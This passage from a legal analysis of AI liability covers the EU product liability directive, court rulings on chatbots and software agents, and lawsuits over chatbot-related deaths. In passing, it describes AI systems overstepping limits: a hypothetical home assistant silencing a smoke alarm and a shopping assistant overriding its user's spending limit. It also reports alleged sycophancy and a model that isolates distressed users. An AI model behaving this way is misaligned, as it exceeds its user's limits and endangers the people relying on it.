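Once Jonas has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes the defect, the causal link or both excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court presumes whatever he cannot prove, as long as he shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

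### Whether "it learned this itself" helps the maker

Article 11 gives the maker two defences that seem to suit a product that changes after sale. The maker can try to prove that the assistant probably did not have the defect at the time of sale, or that nobody could have discovered the defect.

The first defence fails if the defect lies in software still under the maker's control, and a maker has control if it can supply updates. Most makers of home assistants can supply them. A maker that sold a device it could never update would keep the defence. Like the control test in agency law, the rule therefore gives makers some reason to give up a means of fixing their products.

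Even that maker would struggle to use the defence. Jonas could argue that the defect was the assistant's ability to acquire the habit, rather than the habit itself, and that this ability existed on the day he bought it. The directive's preamble supports him, since it states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

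The other defence, usually called the state-of-the-art or development-risk defence, requires the maker to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. The standard is objective, so a maker that never tested for the defect cannot plead ignorance if someone else could have found it. If the maker keeps control of the product after the sale, later knowledge counts too. Under the German bill, the relevant moment is when the product leaves the maker's control. A university paper published two months before the fire could therefore defeat the defence.

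Whether a defect was discoverable depends on how broadly a court describes it, as does foreseeability in American law. Engineers have long known that a system trained on people's reactions can learn to suppress warnings that people find annoying, so a defect described that way was discoverable.

Gerhard Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer successfully used the German version of this defence. He attributes this partly to Germany's highest civil court, which does not allow the defence for manufacturing defects. If a court decided that Jonas's assistant had departed from its intended design by learning something other units had not, the maker might lose the defence on that ground too. But the German cases mostly involve ordinary goods, and manufacturers have a better chance of succeeding with the defence when the product is a learning system.

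The maker would do better to argue that Jonas taught the assistant the habit, since that could reduce his compensation. Arguing that "it learned this itself" draws attention to how the maker designed the learning. Neither argument is likely to help against Mira.

### Which states have adopted the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, and Article 18 lets them restrict or remove the state-of-the-art defence under certain conditions. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted the directive. Twelve other states had draft laws, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had consulted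 on a draft, but its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December.

Germany keeps the state-of-the-art defence except for genetically engineered products, and Hungary restricts it for medicines that patients use as instructed. Finland plans to continue excluding it altogether. If Jonas had lived in Helsinki, the maker could not have argued that the assistant's habit was impossible to discover with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith also reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the presumptions, which may conflict with the directive. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may lead claimants to sue in whichever country favours them most.

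Late adoption matters because individuals generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian with the same assistant would have to rely on the old national law until Austria adopted the new one, although judges should interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Thorough records or thin ones

The directive gives makers mixed incentives to test. Strict liability removes the simplest reason not to, but whether the victim can prove a defect may still depend on records.

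A maker that withholds the results of tests on its assistant risks a presumption that the product was defective. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the maker's disposal, so it does not apply to tests the maker never ran. The 2019 experts proposed a presumption for missing logs as well as withheld ones. Under the final directive, a missing record can lead to a presumption only indirectly, for example if another safety law required the maker to keep it and its absence amounts to a relevant breach. The 2022 proposal included an explicit power to order companies to preserve evidence, but the final directive does not, so that power depends on national law.

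Thin records can nevertheless be expensive. If Jonas shows that a defect is likely and too difficult to prove fully, the maker needs evidence to rebut the presumption. Suppose a maker faces 100 claims of €50,000 each, and its assistant really was defective in half of them. With thorough records, the courts decide every case correctly and the maker pays €2.5 million. With thin records, the outcome depends on what victims can show without the maker's help:

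| Claims in which victims can show a likely defect | Maker pays with thin records | Effect of keeping thorough records |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | €3.5 million | Saves €1 million |
| 50 of 100 | €2.5 million | No difference |
| 20 of 100 | €1 million | Costs €1.5 million |

The directive therefore rewards makers for keeping thorough records when victims can detect the harm themselves. Jonas, for example, knows his kitchen burned, and his app shows when the assistant silenced the alarm. But makers benefit from thin records when only they could find the pattern, as when an assistant runs the heating slightly too low in thousands of elderly people's homes. The residents' families might never learn enough to make a claim plausible, and until then they cannot demand the maker's files.

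Makers also have reason to be careful about who writes those files. One submission to the Bundestag's hearing on the German bill asked for protection of trade secrets and warned against extensive documentation duties. Reed Smith advises companies to review how long they keep documents and to protect confidential legal analysis. It adds that many EU countries do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure. A maker that wants a frank explanation of why its assistant silenced the alarm may therefore ask an outside law firm to commission it.

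## Court rulings on commercial bots and software agents

Courts have had to settle disputes about software under existing law. In one, software reinstated an insurance policy, and in four others it misinformed an airline passenger, traded cryptocurrency, rejected job applicants and made purchases. In each case, one side stood to gain from how the judges characterized the software.

### Companies that disowned their programs

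In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), State Farm, an American insurer, asked a federal court to declare that it owed nothing on a Kansas driver's policy after an accident. The claim against him exceeded $10,000, according to the opinion on Leagle, a legal database. His policy had lapsed because he had not paid the premium. After the accident, he told State Farm's local agent what had happened and paid, and the company's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident.

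State Farm blamed the computer and argued that holding the company to the mistake would penalise modern business methods. The appeals court replied that a computer does only what its programmers direct, so the mistake was State Farm's own and the company had to honour the policy. The court's reasoning treated the computer as a tool, but this probably did not decide the result. State Farm's staff knew about the accident and the company had taken the money, so it would very likely have lost if a clerk had made the same mistake by hand.

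The court's reasoning applies poorly to AI agents, because a developer can reply that nobody directed a trained model to do what it did. The reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, does not have this weakness. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused the refund, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

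The phrase "separate legal entity" comes from the tribunal's description of Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, though many accounts attribute it to the airline. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline's wording resembles a standard clause in airline contracts under which no agent, servant or representative may change the terms. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. It may therefore have meant only that a chatbot, like a call-centre worker, could not rewrite its refund policy. That would be a much more ordinary argument than the defence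 California later barred in AB 316, that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, so it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot". He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The description of the chatbot did not decide this case either, since the airline would probably still have lost under apparent authority if he had treated the chatbot as a legal agent.

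Air Canada also gained nothing by not saying what kind of chatbot it used, because Rivers still found it careless. When it offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, he assumed the evidence would not have helped it. But the sum was small, and the ruling does not bind other courts. An airline facing a thousand such claims would have defended itself more thoroughly.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

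In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal faced a harder question, because the law of mistake depends on what somebody knew, and no human knew about the trades when they happened.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market liquid. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so it stopped placing orders. Six days later, so few orders remained that the exchange's software classified two customers as unable to repay the ether they had borrowed and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

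The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it found too few orders to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known. Quoine asked the court to imagine that the traders had met on an exchange floor, where anyone offered 250 times the market price would have suspected an error. B2C2 replied that both sides' programs had worked as designed.

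The majority sided with B2C2. It stressed that the programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Since such a program can do only what its programmer has set it to do, the court looked at the programmer's state of mind. It considered whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to exploit that. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote most of the software, had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and protect his firm in unusual conditions. When he discovered the trades, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The judges thought he would not have reacted that way if he had planned to exploit such a breakdown. They also held that the buyers' mistake concerned how the exchange would operate, not a term of the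 contract.

Treating the program as a tool therefore determined whose knowledge mattered, but the outcome depended on the evidence about Boonen. The majority also counted anything that he or anyone else running the program learned before the trades, and treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. However, a firm that simply leaves its program unwatched overnight learns nothing and so faces less liability.

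Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that Lord Mance, a British judge, was the only dissenter. He wanted to adapt the rules so that a court could also consider whether a party was trying to keep the benefit of a mistake after discovering it. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades because any reasonable trader who saw these prices the next morning would have realised that something had gone badly wrong. Under his approach, a firm gains no advantage by failing to watch its software.

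It would also be easier to apply to AI agents. Nobody at the software firm wrote a rule telling Ana's assistant to put a discount ahead of her spending limit, so a judge who looked for the programmer's reasons would find none. The majority's test could still help her if the mistake concerned the price and the wholesaler had acted deliberately, for instance by listing beans at ten times the usual price because it knew only malfunctioning assistants would buy them.

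### A vendor as the employers' agent

In the first three cases, a company was answering for its own program or trying to escape a bargain its software had made. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2024), by contrast, the defendant had sold its software to other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been turned down every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

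Workday described itself as a software vendor not covered by the discrimination laws, which apply to employers and employment agencies. But those laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants, and he quoted Workday's offer on its website to "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

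Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the claim because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software was not applying employers' criteria "in a rote way" but was "participating in the decision-making process". The legal agent was Workday, not its software. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

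At this stage, whether the software was described as an agent or a tool very nearly decided the case, and the agent description hurt the developer. Lin rejected any distinction between human and software decision-makers as artificial, because employers could otherwise avoid the law by buying a program to do what an outside firm's staff could not lawfully do. She asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agent liability, apparently nobody would be liable.

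Her test gives vendors a reason to present their software as carrying out the customer's instructions, and perhaps to build it that way. A vendor could let each employer set the weight given to experience or test scores, and then argue that the employer made the decision. That argument would be weaker if most employers kept the default settings.

Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday* reports that the US employment regulator, the EEOC, had filed a brief supporting the agent theory, and that the ruling let the claim proceed to discovery. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither order decided whether the tools discriminated. In the first order, Lin had to accept Mobley's allegations as true. She still dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency and found that he had not adequately alleged intentional discrimination.

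### Whose tool is a shopping agent?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the only one of the five that clearly involves an AI agent in the current sense. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorise this. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts.

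Perplexity argues that its AI shopping assistant acts for the user and with the user's permissions. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant did far more than display pages, and pointed out that Perplexity had likened it to an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", and another judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

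On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. The federal anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers.

But calling the assistant a "tool" could not settle the case by itself, because both the user and Perplexity were using it. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The court wrote that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, a blog that follows AI litigation). Perplexity won because only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon's servers. If Ana's assistant logged in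 to the wholesaler's site from the software firm's servers instead of her laptop, a court could reach the opposite result, even though Ana would notice no difference. Ropes & Gray therefore advises AI companies to pay attention to how they build their products.

The judges were also reluctant to read a criminal statute broadly, since Amazon's reading might have criminalized merely using an AI browser. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), they expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort. Framing the assistant as a tool protected Perplexity here because it made the customer the one who acted. Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users. Amazon can still restrict what they do through its terms of service, and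 it might try to bring hacking claims against them.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The panel had sent the case back to the district court, where Amazon can continue its lawsuit without the order.

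### When the description mattered

No court in these cases held the software itself responsible. Describing it as an agent or a tool had little effect when only one company could be held responsible for the program and a customer had relied on it, as in the State Farm and Air Canada cases. The description mattered much more when two parties could be held responsible for the same software and the court had to choose between them.

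Workday and Perplexity, the two developers that sold software for others to use, preferred to describe it as a tool, while their opponents emphasised how much it did by itself. This preference fits negligence and product liability law, where most doctrines also favour developers who use tool framing. Yet Workday lost its motion and Perplexity won its appeal. The statutes explain much of the difference. Discrimination laws mention agents and courts read them broadly, whereas courts read criminal laws narrowly. The consequences differed too. A win for Workday might have left nobody liable for some discrimination, but Amazon could still enforce its terms against users after Perplexity's win.

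In both cases, the developer's opponent also used the developer's own publicity against it. Lin relied on Workday's website, while the Ninth Circuit was not persuaded by Perplexity's comparison with a human shopper. Developers can therefore expect judges to see their advertising, but cannot predict how much weight judges will give it.

Five rulings from three countries are a small sample, and lawyers discuss them partly because they are striking. The programs in *Bockhorst* and *Quoine* followed fixed rules, and the *Moffatt* decision does not describe how the chatbot worked. The Ninth Circuit decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, on a limited record. Many other disputes end in settlement or private arbitration without a public ruling. A company that expects a judge to reject its account of the software has good reason to settle, so the published cases may not show how often companies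 blame their software or how often that defense succeeds.

The sample also contains almost nothing about misaligned behaviour. None of the five rulings depended on a developer's safety tests or internal reports of a model acting against instructions. *Quoine* comes closest, because Boonen had to explain in court why he chose a price of 10 bitcoin, and his firm won partly because the judges believed him.

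## Lawsuits over harm from chatbots

Families who sue over a death usually claim that the developer knew what its chatbot might do, so their cases, unlike the commercial disputes, bring the company's safety research into court. Most of these cases are at an early stage and have produced few findings. A complaint gives only one side's account, and a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that account is true, as Lin did in *Mobley*.

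### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had previously employed the founders and later rehired them. The order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises her allegations that the characters stuttered to convey nervousness, displayed the dots that show someone typing, and often insisted they were real people. She also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and that her son did not understand that the character he had grown attached to was not real.

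In a motion quoted by *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies compared her case to "earlier dismissed suits about music, movies, television, and video games". The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims because users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. It also argued that the app was a service, that the app's output was intangible content, and that it owed Sewell no legal duty.

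Judge Anne Conway rejected most of these arguments for the time being in May 2025. She let the company rely on its users' rights, noting that the chatbot has no rights because it is not a person. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". The company had compared its chatbots to video-game characters without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. Conway cited a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI model decide which posts to remove.

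Describing a chatbot as an agent therefore weakens the company's speech defence. If the model composed the words by itself, the company may struggle to show that any human was expressing an idea. But if the company claims the words as its own expression, it can hardly deny responsibility for the harm they cause. Its best reply, which Conway did not rule out, is that listeners have a right to hear speech regardless of who or what produced it.

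Judge Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it. Missing age checks clearly concern the app. Human mannerisms are harder to classify, because a chatbot's "Uhm" is both a design decision and part of the message. A social media company can change which posts it recommends without rewriting them, but a developer can't make its chatbot less affectionate without changing what users read. Conway counted the mannerisms among the design allegations, but a jury would still have had to separate the harm they caused from the harm caused by the words.

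The judge found no special relationship between the company and Sewell, since it never had custody of him. But she found that the defendants had a duty of care because they had allegedly released something that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it. She dismissed only the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia.

Gervais and Nay note that Conway then refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Character.AI had settled by June 2026. No jury decided whether the design was defective or caused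 Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on speech.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case".

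Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by a law firm that defends companies, lists some of those alleged choices. The parents say OpenAI made ChatGPT constantly available and never judgmental, knowing that users' emotional reliance on it would bring "market dominance". They also say the company knew such features would endanger minors without safeguards, and could have detected Adam's crisis and intervened.

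Safety researchers might call a chatbot misaligned if it keeps agreeing with a distressed user. The Raines' lawyers have good reason to avoid that description, because it makes the behavior sound like an accident of training. Describing the behavior as a deliberate choice points to people who could have chosen differently, and may support punitive damages.

Futurism reports that OpenAI, in its answer to the lawsuit, attributed any harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" and said that he had broken its terms of service. This defense describes ChatGPT as a tool, and California's AB 316 does not bar it, because OpenAI is blaming the user instead of the AI.

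The terms may not help much against a teenager, since minors can usually cancel their contracts. For that reason, Garcia disclaimed any contract her son had made with Character Technologies. OpenAI's monitoring may also weaken the argument that Adam's use was unforeseeable. According to the complaint, it flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide. If so, OpenAI had at least an automated record of the danger while he was still using the product.

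In February 2026, a Superior Court of California order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought together several lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. By 1 December, 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that its design makes it a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, calls the outcome unclear because courts have typically viewed software as a service.

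### Two shootings and the duty to warn

When a user hurts someone else, the victim never accepted any terms or chose to use the chatbot. But the developer can blame the user, who committed a crime.

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the victims, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped the shooter plan the attack. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that state authorities had already said the chatbot gave him relevant information. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and argues that it could not have known about his plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has since responded that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit, according to Law360's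 *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* reports that the plaintiff's claims include negligent entrustment. A victim might bring the same claim against someone who lent a car to a visibly drunk driver. The claim treats the car as a tool that the driver misused, but holds the lender liable because the misuse was foreseeable. Plaintiffs can therefore also describe AI as a tool, provided they can show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the user was dangerous.

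OpenAI has a harder time denying knowledge in lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's account eight months earlier. Employees discussed whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. In its motion to dismiss, which became public in less redacted form on 7 December, OpenAI argues that the law did not require it to tell them. The company denies having the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

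That argument also depends on how the company describes ChatGPT. The more a chatbot looks and sounds like a confidant rather than a writing tool, the more naturally a plaintiff can compare its maker's customers to a therapist's patients. *Garcia* suggests that plaintiffs may not need this comparison, because Conway found that releasing a risky product created a duty, without finding any special relationship. But her decision does not bind the judges in either shooting case, and a duty to make a product safer is not the same as a duty to call the police.

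### The states' complaints

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged failings, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General describes ChatGPT as "a tool that feigns human compassion" and claims that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted". The first phrase describes an instrument and the second could describe an accomplice, but the lawsuit seeks to hold only OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, responsible. In September, the state asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

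On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Many of the allegations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta, whose handling of its own research had also drawn criticism.

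A claim about misleading statements largely avoids the choice between agent and tool, because the alleged wrong is what the company told the public. If the company called ChatGPT trustworthy and had reason to know it was not, it matters little whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

The states also accuse OpenAI of setting out to manipulate people and keep them engaged, and they cite ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them, as evidence. OpenAI could answer that training produced the sycophancy by accident. That would help it deny the motive, but it would also raise the question of when the company found out and what it told users.

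### Defences that describe the chatbot as a tool

The oldest of these defences is that information is not a product. Conway's order cites decisions that refused to apply strict product liability to the ideas in video games, films and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. On this view, a chatbot resembles a book, and the reader decides what to do with it. The comparison is reasonable when someone asks a factual question and gets an answer they could also find in a library. It is much weaker when a system remembers what a lonely user told it and replies at any hour like a friend.

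Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. Courts have also protected services that offer "neutral tools", such as a blank form that users can fill in lawfully or unlawfully. A developer could argue that its chatbot is a neutral tool because it responds to users' prompts with patterns learned from other people's writing. But under the statute, anyone who helps to create information, even in part, is also a provider of it, and a chatbot usually composes its own sentences. The defence therefore works best for software that does the least by itself, such as a program that repeats a web page word for word.

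Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. *Garcia* is weak evidence of this, because Conway's order was based on other arguments. Joshi's lawyers have prepared for a Section 230 defence. According to Law Commentary, they argue that ChatGPT works more like a consumer product than a passive platform.

**User misuse** is the most flexible defence, because a company can raise it whether its chatbot is a product, a service or a publication. A jury may readily blame an adult who planned a murder, but will probably be less willing to blame a child in distress. Each new lawsuit weakens the defence by making the same kind of misuse easier to foresee. Joshi said in a statement quoted by PBS that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because of earlier cases.

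### Why plaintiffs do not accuse the chatbot

Lawyers for the victims often use agent framing outside the formal claims. Orlando Weekly reports that Joshi's legal team alleges the shooter used ChatGPT as a "co-conspirator". Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman's parents allege the chatbot was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it advised her about her medication. But the defendants listed in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* are eleven OpenAI companies and the alleged shooter, and the parents also sued OpenAI.

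The chatbot has no money and cannot be sued, and pleading that it did wrong could also help OpenAI. The company could then present itself as a bystander, or argue that software cannot commit a wrong for which an employer would be liable. AB 316 would block the simplest form of the bystander argument in California, but not necessarily elsewhere. Calling the chatbot a defective product treats the company as the one who acted and lets plaintiffs plead strict liability.

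Plaintiffs who plead human-like design as a defect can use agent framing without its disadvantages. They must explain the harm by showing why a teenager would trust a chatbot as he would trust a person, and explain who should pay by showing that somebody built it. They can do both by alleging that the company designed its product to seem like a person.

Garcia's complaint quotes a concern among Google employees that people read fluent text as coming from someone with "accountability for what is said". It alleges that the characters were defective because they gave that impression although no such person existed. On this theory, the danger is that a chatbot looks like an agent without being one. A developer therefore cannot answer by insisting that its chatbot is only a tool, because that would concede the half of the plaintiff's case that says the chatbot is not an agent.

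These lawsuits also give developers a reason to make chatbots less human, at least for children. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation representing several plaintiffs, alleges that ChatGPT's design exploits users' vulnerabilities to create dependency. A developer could respond by removing expressions of affection, ending long conversations, or reminding users that they are talking to software. Plaintiffs could later cite any of these changes as the safer alternative design that courts often require them to show, especially if a competitor had already adopted it.

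### Internal findings as proof of knowledge

The claim against Google in *Garcia* shows most clearly how safety research can enter a lawsuit. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. In Florida, that claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong, not just careless or even reckless ignorance of it. Garcia alleged that internal Google reports had revealed dangers in LaMDA, the language model on which Character.AI was allegedly based. Conway held that Garcia had alleged more than ignored warning signs and that the allegations could support an inference of actual knowledge.

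Garcia also alleged that Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. In the complaint, this cautious decision helps to show that Google understood the danger. A company that had never studied the model would have had an easier defence to this claim, but not to Garcia's other theory, that Google had supplied a defective component, because strict liability does not depend on knowledge.

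How much a written finding hurts therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the company must have known | What a written finding adds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for design | Usually nothing, though many courts ask whether the risk was foreseeable | Evidence of the risk, and perhaps of a safer design |
| Negligence | What a reasonable company would have known | Proof that it did know |
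| Negligent entrustment | That this user was dangerous, or facts suggesting it | Possibly the central proof, if it concerns the user's account |
| Aiding and abetting | The wrongdoing itself | Possibly the difference between having a claim and having none |
| Misleading the public | Varies by state | A contrast with what the company advertised |

The two shooting cases suggest that monitoring individual users creates a similar legal disadvantage. In the Florida case, OpenAI could argue that it did not know what the user planned. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it had already banned the user, so it had to rely more on arguing that it had no duty to tell anyone. A company that wanted only to limit its liability might decide to monitor less, but it would then catch fewer users before they hurt someone and might look careless.

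Records can also help a defendant. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter's relevant requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures come from the same conversation records that are central to the plaintiffs' case. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the records selectively, although until the previous week it had asked the court to keep the quoted excerpts secret. Judge Jacqueline Corley ordered most of the excerpts released. A developer can therefore expect outsiders to read its records, and will want those records to show both when it noticed a problem and what it did in response.

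The states' complaints also cite whistleblowers and OpenAI's voluntary admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. If that claim succeeds, a developer could be liable for the test itself as well as for ignoring the result. That might discourage reckless testing, but it could also discourage careful tests of dangerous behaviour unless courts distinguish between the two.

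A researcher who finds that her company's chatbot discourages teenagers from confiding in anyone else could write that "the model isolates users", or that "our reward for longer conversations teaches the model to isolate users". Both sentences show that the company knew of the risk. The second also identifies a cause within the company's control and implies a safer design, which makes it more useful to engineers fixing the problem and to a plaintiff trying to prove a defect. Describing the model as an agent is a poor defence in court, but in a research report it can conceal which human decision produced the behaviour, so a lawyer reviewing the draft would probably prefer the first sentence.

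The complaints do not establish that researchers write this way, or that OpenAI or Google did less research because of the lawsuits, but employees can see from them that they may be sued personally. Tech Justice Law's July 2026 complaint, *Winters v. OpenAI*, names Altman and up to ten unidentified employees as defendants alongside the company. A researcher who thinks she could be named has a reason to choose her words carefully, even if her employer encourages her to be frank.

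## Experiments on how people assign blame for AI conduct

A researcher's choice between "the model isolates users" and "our reward teaches the model to isolate users" affects a verdict only if jurors respond to the difference. Commentators often assume that people do. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that human-like wording in policy can shift perceived agency away from developers. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) argues that treating AI as responsible absolves designers and institutions. Both are opinion pieces without new data.

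Psychologists who have tested the idea measured how much people blame the AI, how much they blame a company, and how much money they would make someone pay. People who blame the AI more do not necessarily blame the company less or demand less money. A juror could think Ana's assistant behaved terribly when it ordered the wrong chemical and still want its developer to pay for all of the barista's injuries.

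### Blame for the AI

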